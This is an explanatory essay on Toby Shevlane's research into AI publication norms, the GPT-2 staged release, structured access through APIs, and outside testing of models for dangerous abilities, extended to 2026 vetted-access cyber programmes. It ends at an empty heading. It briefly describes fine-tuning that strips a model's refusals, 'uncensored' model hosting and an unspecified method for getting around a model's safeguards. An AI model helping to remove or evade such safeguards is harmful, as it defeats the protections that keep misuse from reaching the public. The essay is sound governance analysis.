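# Toby Shevlane on publishing AI research, structured access and testing models for extreme risks

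## Who is Toby Shevlane, and what problem did his work begin with?

Toby Shevlane is a researcher in AI governance, the study of how laws, institutions and company rules should guide the development and use of artificial intelligence. Most of his published work is about whether AI developers should give others access to what they build, and on what terms. He now runs Mantic, a London company that builds AI systems to forecast world events.

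He took up the question as a doctoral student in law at Oxford, where he began collecting material in 2019. His thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence* (2023), is about how AI researchers share their work. He was also a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and GovAI's page *Toby Shevlane* lists him as an affiliate. He then went to the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. In 2024 he founded Mantic with Ben Day. Day has a Cambridge doctorate in machine learning, according to Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth*.

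Shevlane made his main arguments in three papers. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), he and Allan Dafoe, the founder of GovAI, asked whether publishing AI research does more to help people who would misuse it or people who would prevent the misuse. *Structured Access* (2022), which he wrote alone, argues for letting people use an AI system without giving them a copy. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), written with 20 co-authors, argues that developers should test their systems for dangerous abilities and use the results when deciding what to train and release.

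### Mantic

Mantic works on judgmental forecasting, which means estimating the probability of events, such as a coup or a change in trade policy, that have too little data for a statistical model and so require research and reasoning. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a two-phase system in which research agents collect background on a question, then a language model reads their summary and produces a probability. Mantic at first used other companies' models without further training. In early 2026 it trained one of them on about 10,000 questions with known answers, rewarding it for putting more probability on what happened. The model's test score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above the best general models. Thinking Machines' *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes a newer system that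 uses one model for both research and prediction.

Mantic came eighth of 549 in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, according to the blog Guild of Scientific Troubadours (2025). A year later, Mantic and one other AI system finished ahead of all 600-odd humans. In November 2025, Shevlane had told the forecaster Robert de Neufville that within a few months it would no longer be clear that such systems were worse than the professionals, and that prediction has held up. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a separate contest in summer 2026 in which ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a gap that chance could easily explain, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. People still took the top four individual places.

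### What a developer has to share

An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to do something. A fairly short piece of code defines its structure, and a very long list of numbers, called the weights, determines what it does. The weights set the strength of the connections inside the model's neural network, and training is the process of finding these numbers. Training a large model can cost millions of dollars, but copying the file that contains the finished weights costs almost nothing.

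Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, for any purpose, without being monitored. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples to change its behavior. Fine-tuning needs far less computation than the original training, and it can stop a model from refusing harmful requests as easily as it can improve its legal drafting. When a developer puts the weights online for anyone to download, known as an open-weight release, it therefore gives up control over the model's later behavior. The release is also irreversible in practice, since the developer cannot recall the copies.

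The main alternative is an API (application programming interface). The model stays on the developer's computers, users send it requests, and the developer returns the answers. The developer can refuse a customer, keep records or switch the service off. A developer can also start with an API and publish the weights later. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), when the company Thinking Machines released a model in November 2026, it kept the weights closed at first and let customers query and fine-tune the model on its own service. It planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete.

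A research group's choice among these has depended a good deal on publication norms, a field's shared expectations about which results to publish, when and in what form. In AI, those norms have strongly favored releasing everything, and the thesis begins with the reasons for this.

### Machines that travel as scientific findings

In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane describes an ordinary AI research project. The researchers change something about how they train a model, measure the result on standard tasks, and write a paper for a big conference. They also upload the code, which lets others repeat the experiment, like a biologist's lab notebook. They often upload the trained model too, because no description is as complete as the model itself, and other scientists can then check that it performs as the paper says.

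These are good scientific reasons, which makes the problem hard. If a researcher withholds a model, outsiders can no longer check the claim properly. The expectation to share the weights is also strongest for large models, which are likely to be the most capable. Code is enough when retraining a model takes a few hours, but colleagues generally expect the weights themselves when it takes weeks and thousands of dollars.

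Shevlane sees a problem in applying these rules to AI. Physicists who publish an optical experiment release a description of it, but AI researchers who publish a model release a working tool that a stranger can adapt and deploy the same day. He writes that AI systems go out into the world with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", since reviewers ask whether the model works as well as claimed and whether the paper cites the right work, but nobody is responsible for asking what people will do with it. If governments step in, they tend to regulate companies that use AI in their services, by which time the model has already spread widely. He also worried that if the customs of 2019 still applied when researchers built machines more generally intelligent than people, those machines would spread in the same way, before anyone had decided who should have them.

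To analyze this, he borrowed the concept of a knowledge-control regime from Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the Human Genome Project in *Reordering Life* (2017). Such a regime is a set of rules about who may see, use and share a piece of knowledge, and what obligations people have to each other regarding it. Examples include military classification, patents and therapist confidentiality. The rules may be laws or just customs, and they may serve to restrict knowledge or to spread it.

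Hilgartner described the relationships inside a regime using categories from the legal philosopher Wesley Hohfeld, of which rights and privileges matter most here. When one person has a right, another has a corresponding duty. For example, if a scientist has a right to see the data behind a published experiment, its authors have a duty to supply them. A privilege is a freedom to act that others have no right to stop. Under the rules of AI conferences, authors have a right to a citation when someone builds on their work, but everyone else has the privilege of using it. An author who dislikes an application cannot stop it through the conference system and would have to turn to something like a patent, which AI researchers seldom seek.

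The concept is useful because it makes clear that open publication is a set of rules with winners and losers, where a researcher inside the field would see only an absence of restrictions. It also treats openness as one regime among several, which raises the question of what openness leaves out. Shevlane argues that it gives no role to risks to society. Hilgartner had studied how such regimes change along with the science, and Shevlane went on to ask how concern about harm becomes part of the rules for sharing research.

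He studied three attempts between 2019 and 2021: OpenAI's gradual release of its language model GPT-2, the API through which it offered the successor, GPT-3, and the ethics reviews that AI conferences introduced for papers. He drew on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, as well as blog posts, Twitter arguments and other public material. He compared the attempts by their aims, what gave people the power to enforce them, and how people were supposed to find out about the risks.

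The thesis is mainly descriptive, and Shevlane says he does not try to establish how large the risks of AI are or who ought to govern it. Two of the three cases start at OpenAI, and he did not have free access to the company's internal deliberations, so the thesis provides only weak evidence about its motives. It provides much better evidence about how the rest of the field responded, which was his main interest because he thought no single laboratory could change the field's rules by acting alone. The GPT-2 case is the clearest evidence for that view.

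### GPT-2 and the limits of one laboratory's restraint

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained on a large body of web text to predict the next word. A user could give it an opening sentence, and it would continue word by word, producing a surprisingly coherent story or news article. OpenAI's staff worried that people would use the model to flood the internet with fake text, so the company published the research paper and a small version of the model but withheld the full version, the training data and the training code.

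OpenAI planned a staged release, in which it would put out larger versions over time and watch what people did with each before going further. The February version had 124 million weights, also called parameters. OpenAI followed it with versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

Holding back a model keeps it from the public only as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent. If five groups can train such a model and four keep theirs private, the fifth decides when everybody gets one. This is a particular problem for a staged release, where the developer wants to learn from the small model before deciding about the large one, because someone else may publish an equivalent of the large one first. OpenAI had also explained in its paper how GPT-2 worked, so a competent team had most of the instructions for building a similar model.

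Other groups tested the arrangement within months. In May researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model as large as the full GPT-2, which they had trained to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. They also withheld the largest version at first. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 using free computing time that Google gave to researchers, and that he was going to publish it. He changed his mind after conversations with people at OpenAI and elsewhere, mostly because of the precedent it would set. Even if this model was fairly harmless, researchers would need the habit of holding back when a worse one came along.

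On August 20 OpenAI published a six-month review concluding that coordination among laboratories was difficult but possible. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, students at Brown University, released their own replication at the full 1.5 billion parameters, twice the size of the largest version OpenAI had made public. They had adapted Grover's public code and used OpenAI's description of the training data to assemble a substitute. They estimated that the computation cost about $50,000.

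Shevlane calls the staged release partially successful, which seems about right. A few groups followed OpenAI's lead and withheld similar models, which had not been normal in the field, but a series of other releases undercut the effort. Leahy's case shows that someone with no obligation to listen could still be persuaded. But persuasion had to work on everyone, and it failed with two students. In Hohfeld's terms, OpenAI had given up its own privilege to publish and had no right to stop anyone else from using theirs. The staged release gained OpenAI roughly six months, and whether that delay was useful depends on what people would have done with the model in February.

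The evidence on that point is thin. When OpenAI released the full model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also reported that in surveys by researchers at Cornell, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.07 for the version with 355 million parameters, and that a group at the Middlebury Institute had found that GPT-2 could be fine-tuned to produce extremist propaganda. So the model could do some of what OpenAI had feared, but few people seem to have used it that way. OpenAI may have exaggerated the danger, or the delay may have worked, although the Brown replication had by then been public for more than two months. There may also have been misuse that OpenAI couldn't see. The staged release depended on watching for misuse, but OpenAI had made this difficult by letting people download the model, since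 they didn't have to report what they did with it and generated text carries no label.

The argument among researchers was only partly about these facts. In his chapter on the case, Shevlane sets out four views of science and society. In the first, scientists produce knowledge and society benefits. In the second, society determines a technology's effects and scientists have little power over them. In the third, the public is a threat to science, so researchers have to manage how people see AI. In the fourth, society helps decide who gets access. Someone who holds the second view will find it odd that a laboratory would withhold a model to protect the public, regardless of what has been reported about misuse.

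Some critics, though, accepted OpenAI's goal but disagreed with how it pursued it. The Grover team found that Grover itself was the best detector of the fake news it generated, with 92% accuracy compared with 73% for other good detectors. Gokaslan and Cohen gave a similar reason for publishing their replication, saying that people trying to detect machine-written text needed a large model to work with. If they were right, OpenAI's caution had also kept a defensive tool from the people most likely to use it well.

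## Does publishing AI research help attackers or defenders more?

The Brown students and the Grover team defended publication on security grounds. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) worked out what must be true for such a defense to hold.

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed their reasoning from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in software usually tells the company that makes it, waits for a fix, and then tells the public. People in that field call this responsible disclosure, and OpenAI used the same phrase for its staged release. Gokaslan used the comparison against OpenAI, pointing out that the delay for a software flaw is often only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, cited information security when he published his own team's language model in full. Shevlane and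 Dafoe worried that openness works well for software flaws because of features of software that AI research may not share.

They ask only whether publishing a result leads to more deliberate misuse or less. They call this the offense-defense balance of knowledge, adapting a term that international relations scholars use for weapons. Their question excludes accidents and indirect effects such as unemployment or military instability. It also excludes most of the reasons for publishing science, including economic growth, faster research and letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing. A result could therefore be bad for security and still worth publishing.

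### What attackers gain

Publication makes no difference to an attacker who would have had the knowledge anyway, whether by discovering it independently or by getting it from another attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Publication also makes no difference to an attacker who can't absorb and apply the research. Whether attackers can do this depends on whether they read and understand research, and on what else they need to use it. Some papers are useless without money and skilled staff, while a finished tool may require nothing else. Defensive research can help attackers too, because they can learn from a detector's design what to avoid.

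The people who gain most are therefore those who can apply a result but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it differs for each part of a publication. A deep scientific insight matters most to strong groups that had almost reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, since strong ones can rebuild it from the paper. Model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train the model.

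Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 would-be attackers. Ten of them can use a research paper, and four of those could have discovered its content themselves, so publishing the paper equips six new attackers. Sixty can use the trained model's weights, and only two of those could have trained the model themselves, so releasing the weights equips 58.

This count treats all attackers alike. The two who could have trained the model themselves might be state agencies able to do more damage than the other 58 together, and withholding the weights would not stop them. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The figure of 60 may also be too low. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint project of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and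 colleagues point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, so ordinary users only have to download it.

### What defenders gain

The same two factors apply to defenders. A publication can give them an idea for a defense or alert them to a danger, but only if they didn't already know of it. Shevlane and Dafoe add three factors that apply only to defenders: how many more people will work on a solution once they know of the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to spread.

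To continue the invented example, suppose that 30 defenders can use the weights and 20 of them could have trained the model. Release then equips ten defenders and 58 attackers. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because one defender with a fix that reaches everybody can stop all 58 attackers, while ten defenders can't stop any without a fix. The rest of the argument therefore depends mostly on whether a fix exists and how hard it is to spread.

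Disclosing software flaws tends to favor defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers would have had a fair chance of finding the flaw anyway, so disclosure helps them less.

Locks are harder to fix than software. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every building. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he was following the customs of computer security. Research on how to make a virus also offers defenders little if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. Publishing research on uranium enrichment would favour attackers even more. If scientists had published the engineering details in the 1960s, they would have helped India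 and Pakistan destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own.

### Why AI looks worse than software

Shevlane and Dafoe think much AI misuse is closer to the hard cases. AI automates things people do, so an attacker can use it to stand in for a person, often by exploiting an ordinary social habit. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch. Researchers could warn the public to be more suspicious, but people may then also stop believing things that are true.

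Many researchers hoped that automatic detection would solve this, but an attacker who has the detector can use it to discard the articles it flags. When the Grover team did this with Grover's articles, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new examples. With the cloned voice, even an accurate detector might be impractical, since someone would have to monitor telephone calls, pay for the computation and deal with false alarms about honest callers.

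Defenders may also need publication less than attackers do. When the misuse happens on a platform like Facebook, the main defender is a company with many AI researchers, who are more likely than most attackers to discover the same insight on their own.

From this, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. The comparison with computer security is better supported than the claim about a significant fraction of cases. They don't count cases, and their main AI examples, fake text and fake voices, are ones where a fix is especially hard to find.

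When an AI system searches code for flaws, by contrast, defenders can run it on their own software and patch what it finds before anyone attacks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, judged that open-weight models added little risk here. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not change the balance between attackers and defenders.

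Those are large assumptions. A published AI system that finds flaws can keep finding new ones for as long as people run it, so defenders have more to fix than if a single flaw were published. They have to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Much therefore depends on who gets to use the system first. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested the Chinese model GLM-5.3 before wider access began, and its weights were released last. This is close to responsible disclosure, applied to a whole model. The 2020 conclusion probably needs changing for flaw-finding AI. Publication could help defenders on balance if they have a head start and their patches reach users before attackers get the weights.

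### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often say that withholding a result is pointless because another group will soon publish it, or because it adds little to what is already public. In the most disputable step of their 2020 paper, Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude both considerations and have researchers ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

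If five groups are about to publish the same thing, each can truthfully say that its own restraint would change nothing, and so all five publish. A commenter on the forum post *marginal risk is bs* illustrated the problem with invented figures. In this example, three developers are each 80% likely to build an AI that could kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

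The commenter corrected the post's estimate of how much risk one developer adds, and the post's author accepted the correction. But the three developers are identical, so each adds less than three points and together their contributions sum to less than nine, even though the risk would be zero if none of them went ahead. Adding up individual effects misses most of the danger, so the question about the whole field is worth asking.

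The refusal is less convincing when some of the other groups won't follow any rule, as happened with GPT-2. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged with a journal to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Shevlane recounts in his thesis that the scheme failed when a French team published the key result elsewhere. Shevlane and Dafoe do count the chance that attackers will discover something independently, presumably because attackers won't obey a research norm. By the same reasoning, they should count a rival laboratory that won't obey one. A researcher also seems to have little reason to ignore what is already public, since no norm can withdraw it. Their question seems right for choosing a norm, but a single laboratory deciding what to do also needs to know what the others will do.

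Large AI companies have since moved the other way. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that took account of competitors' models. OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues argue that a company can't easily measure a rival's abilities or see all its safeguards, that some harms grow with the number of users, and that a single careless company could cause many others to relax their safeguards at once.

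### Marginal risk and the evidence on open weights

The main argument against restricting open-weight models is also based on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk from open models compared with closed models or older technology, such as web search. They ask analysts to take six steps: identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, show what risk open models add, consider how easily defenses could adapt, and state the assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined did not complete all six steps. For instance, studies of biological weapons had shown that open models could supply accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet.

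Incomplete studies don't show that the risk is low, and Kapoor and colleagues don't claim they do. For sexual images made without the subject's consent, they found that open models added considerable risk. Users could fine-tune an image model to depict a specific person and share it with people who had no technical skill, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop.

This approach has a lot in common with the 2020 framework, including its attention to how defenses adapt. They differ mainly in the baseline, the situation an analyst compares the new model with. If the baseline includes every model already released, each release makes the next one look safer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how every model could then seem only slightly riskier than the last while the total risk became unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*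 gives the same warning about successive open-weight releases.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Other open-weight models, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, did about as well. The model added little compared with those, but compared with a world before such models, it added a troubleshooting assistant that anyone could download, at a time when the best models were within five points of estimated human expert performance. Both comparisons are accurate, but a developer that reports only the first leaves out how much open-weight models have added altogether.

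The evidence of actual misuse is strongest for images. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The 2020 framework would predict this, since the tools take little skill to use and the victims have no good defense.

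It is easier to show that people have removed safeguards from text models than to show what harm followed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the hosting site Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "uncensored" in July 2026. The site removed one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites 80 publicly accessible services that could write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. Criminals ran such services on closed models, through APIs, as well as on uncensored open models, so keeping weights private would not have stopped all of them.

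Nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions against treating this as evidence of safety. It is some evidence, but limited, because misuse of downloaded models is as hard to see now as it was with GPT-2. The benefits to defenders are also hard to measure. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt open models and run them on their own machines during an attack. They think this lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers obtain them.

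### What conference ethics reviews changed

Researchers have also tried to weigh such harms before publication. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began asking authors for a statement on their work's possible effects on society, and had ethics reviewers examine papers that raised concerns. Shevlane found in his thesis that these steps changed how authors wrote about risk more than which capabilities spread.

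In 2020, NeurIPS accepted about 1,900 papers and rejected four on ethical grounds. In 2021, it rejected one on ethical grounds. It accepted eight of the nine papers that the 2021 reviewers found most problematic, after the authors revised them. One of the eight described how to identify people from the way they play chess, using methods that might also work on their writing. To get it accepted, the authors only had to add a section saying that researchers should study such identification in a harmless setting first. The GPT-3 paper won a Best Paper award in 2020, though OpenAI had hesitated to publish it for fear of speeding up AI progress.

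Shevlane attributes this mostly to reviewing papers one at a time. Rejection is a harsh penalty, so a conference can use it on very few papers. Most papers also improve general methods only slightly, and reviewers can't trace a particular harm to any one of them. He and Dafoe had recommended judging a line of research by what it was likely to lead to. For example, some critics of OpenAI's caution had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for disinformation, but later models, including Grover, could already write an article to fit a given headline.

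But reviews could also lead authors to remove warnings about risk. In a paper submitted to another conference, ICLR 2022, the authors warned that AI with general human-level abilities might escape human control. A reviewer told them to address the specific implications of their own paper, and they replaced the warning with a statement that they could not foresee any negative social impact.

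## How can people use an AI system without being given a copy of it?

OpenAI's staff in 2019 and the conference reviewers after them had much the same options: publish research, hold it back, or publish part of it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) added another. It pointed out that a model is a file of weights that people can inspect, copy and pass on, but also a tool that, on a suitable computer, can write an essay or sort social media posts. A developer can therefore keep the file and let people use the tool. Shevlane calls this structured access when the developer also sets controls that limit what people can do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it.

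Publishing only part of a model fails because its good and bad uses depend on the same information. Facts are easier to separate, as when a sniffer dog tells police whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. In 2019, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive replies, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to get text out of it. The chatbot couldn't reply without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, including its offensive replies. Shevlane allows that people determined enough to find the code may be more responsible on average, but requiring them to find it is a very rough way to screen users.

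A developer also can't take back information it has shared, or stop the people who receive it from passing it on. Shevlane recounts in his thesis that Amazon once deleted copies of *1984* from customers' Kindles after learning that it had no right to sell them. Amazon could do this only because it controlled the devices' software, and an AI laboratory has no such control over a stranger's computer.

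### Why limits on use need limits on copying

Use controls are limits on who may use a model and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a company that doesn't want people using its language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data. It could instead turn away customers who want to diagnose patients, which keeps the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

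If the company removes the medical text and then publishes everything, a user can fine-tune the model on medical textbooks or rerun the training with them included. Vetting customers doesn't help either, because anyone with a copy can offer it to the people the company turned away. The developer therefore also needs what Shevlane calls modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from getting around the use controls by changing or rebuilding the model.

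These controls are hard to enforce on a user's own machine. Researchers have proposed making a network so sensitive to changes in its weights that fine-tuning ruins it, or encrypting the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Shevlane still considers local control very difficult, but some products have no alternative. A self-driving car, for instance, can't rely on a constant internet connection.

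When a model runs in the cloud and people use it through an API, they have no file to alter, and the developer can change the rules later. Users can still try to copy the model by training a new one on its answers, so developers may limit how many questions each customer can ask.

### The GPT-3 API

OpenAI's API for GPT-3, which opened in 2020, was Shevlane's main example. OpenAI generally allowed customers to use the model for tasks like extracting keywords from a passage. It banned some uses, such as spam, and judged others, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Companies needed approval before launching a product built on GPT-3, and OpenAI's staff sometimes got test log-ins and tried to misuse the product themselves.

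OpenAI didn't want customers to build open-ended chatbots, but its documentation suggested that one confined to mathematics would probably be acceptable. To build one with GPT-3, a developer could put a template of sample questions and answers before whatever the user typed. In Shevlane's illustration, two samples are mathematical questions with correct answers. A third asks who the Democratic presidential candidate was in 1996, and the sample answer is that the chatbot only handles mathematics. Because GPT-3 tended to continue patterns, the template was meant to make it refuse other off-topic questions too. GPT-3 could still answer questions about elections without the template, but OpenAI could check whether the developer kept using it.

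By March 2021, GPT-3 was generating about 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for staff to read, so OpenAI relied on automatic screening. Shevlane's thesis describes one misuse that the screening detected and one that it missed. In April 2021, it emerged that some players of the text game AI Dungeon were using GPT-3 to write sexual stories about children. OpenAI's monitoring detected this, and the company had the game's makers add a filter. Players complained that the filter also blocked harmless phrases like "8-year-old laptop".

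The other case involved Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate who had no access to GPT-3 of his own. He got a doctoral student to run his prompts, and for two weeks he posted the resulting self-help articles online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He stopped by choice, without OpenAI intervening. Nothing in the text showed that he was deceiving his readers, so better screening of the text alone would probably not have caught him.

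The API was still a clear improvement on the staged release of GPT-2, where OpenAI could not undo any step. With GPT-3, OpenAI could offer the largest model from the start and narrow the permitted uses later. But the company loses paying customers when it bans an established use, which gives it a reason to hesitate.

Finer control also seems to have changed which risks OpenAI discussed. Its GPT-3 rules covered medical diagnosis and classifying people by protected characteristics. OpenAI had not discussed these uses with GPT-2, although GPT-2 could probably have done many of the listed tasks. Shevlane suspects that people pay most attention to risks they can do something about. He admits that OpenAI also had more time to think by then, and that GPT-3 was more capable.

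### Letting outsiders study a closed model

In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane proposed three ways for outside scientists to study a model whose weights stay private. Researchers could send in code that analyzes the model's internal workings and get back only the results. Developers could provide versions saved earlier in training, so that outsiders could see how an ability developed. They could also give approved researchers log-ins with deeper access than customers get.

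He also suggested a shared hosting body for developers, such as university laboratories, that can't afford to run a controlled service. It would hold models from many developers, and its experts would decide who could use which abilities.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) assesses how much access outside evaluators get when they test models for dangerous abilities, and distinguishes three levels.

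| Level | What the evaluator can do | Practice as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | The usual arrangement |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal data, such as the probability of each possible next word, or fine-tune the model on chosen examples | Developers had sometimes offered parts of this |
| White-box | Also read and change the model's internal activity and set their own training objective | Outside evaluators had not tried it on a closed model |

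Shevlane's most ambitious proposal, full study of a model's internals from outside, had not yet happened in this kind of testing. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, though, and some private arrangements may go further. They put versions from earlier in training at the lowest level of access, and think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI probably requires developers who sign it to supply them. The code also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

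Developers have a real security reason to limit access, because even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. But Charnock and colleagues think grey-box access is clearly feasible, since evaluators can work through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Black-box tests can miss abilities that fine-tuning would bring out, which matters if a company uses the results to decide whether to release a model.

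### Mythos and the vetted users of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of them, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software.

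In June Anthropic announced about 150 more partners, based in over 15 countries. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose organizations that met its security requirements and for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, reporting and patching them had become the slow part of the work.

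Anthropic later offered similar abilities to the public in models called Fable, with safeguards that block or limit risky work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the public Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which is available only to vetted users, are the same underlying model. Anthropic thus offers one model as two different tools, which is Shevlane's distinction in practice. In August the company also put Mythos 5 inside a code-scanning product. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, users of the product get only certain outputs, such as a flaw or a patch, so the model is confined in much the same way as the mathematics chatbot.

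Since October, security workers have been able to apply for three tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The lowest, for defensive work, is open to individuals who prove their identity and describe what they do, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The middle tier is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission. They need evidence such as professional certifications or a redacted test report, and can have up to 75 users. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, with up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. In every tier, Anthropic bans some uses, including extortion and election interference, and normally requires users to let it retain their data to look for misuse.

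OpenAI admitted a wider group from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted its approach in April with Anthropic's much shorter list. Vetted defenders in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program get fewer refusals. OpenAI also offered a separate version of GPT-5.5 for authorized attack testing, with stronger verification and account controls. OpenAI tells applicants it does not expect these checks to prevent all misuse. That seems right, since a verified user can still run prompts for someone else, as Porr's friend did. User limits and the company-controlled devices that Anthropic requires in its upper tiers make this harder.

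### Who decides who gets in?

One objection to structured access is that it gives a lot of power to companies, which also have a commercial interest in selling the service. Organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

Shevlane replies that publishing a model doesn't share out power in the way people assume. He again uses Hohfeld's categories, in which a power is the ability to change what other people may do. Someone who downloads a model gains the freedom to use it but no power over how anyone else uses it. "Democratizing" AI can therefore mean letting many people use it or letting people decide together how it should be used. Open release widens use but undermines collective decisions, because they are hard to enforce on everyone who has a copy.

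He also doubts that wide availability mainly helps the weak. An employee, for example, can't simply put the boss under AI surveillance. To limit the companies' power, governments could set rules for access, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children, or an independent body could set the standards.

This is a good answer to the claim that open release gives the public control of AI. It is a weaker defense of structured access as companies practice it, because their customers don't make the rules either. A company can also cut its customers off, which nobody can do to people with a downloaded copy.

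That difference became important on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. It said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of getting around Fable's safeguards, and considered the method too narrow to justify a recall. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept the preview version.

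The government lifted the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic agreed to conditions such as reporting malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government could reimpose the controls, an ability some European lawmakers called a "kill switch". OpenAI had meanwhile limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

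The order confirmed that a developer can withdraw a cloud model, which Shevlane counted as an advantage. It also showed that government involvement doesn't by itself make decisions about access accountable, since one government's decision affected users around the world who had no say in it. Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, which is close to what Shevlane had in mind. For ordinary applications, though, the companies still mostly decide who gets access. Anthropic reserves the right to withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Shevlane's reply shows how a better arrangement could work, but in 2026 most of that arrangement doesn't exist yet.

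### What an API can't hold back

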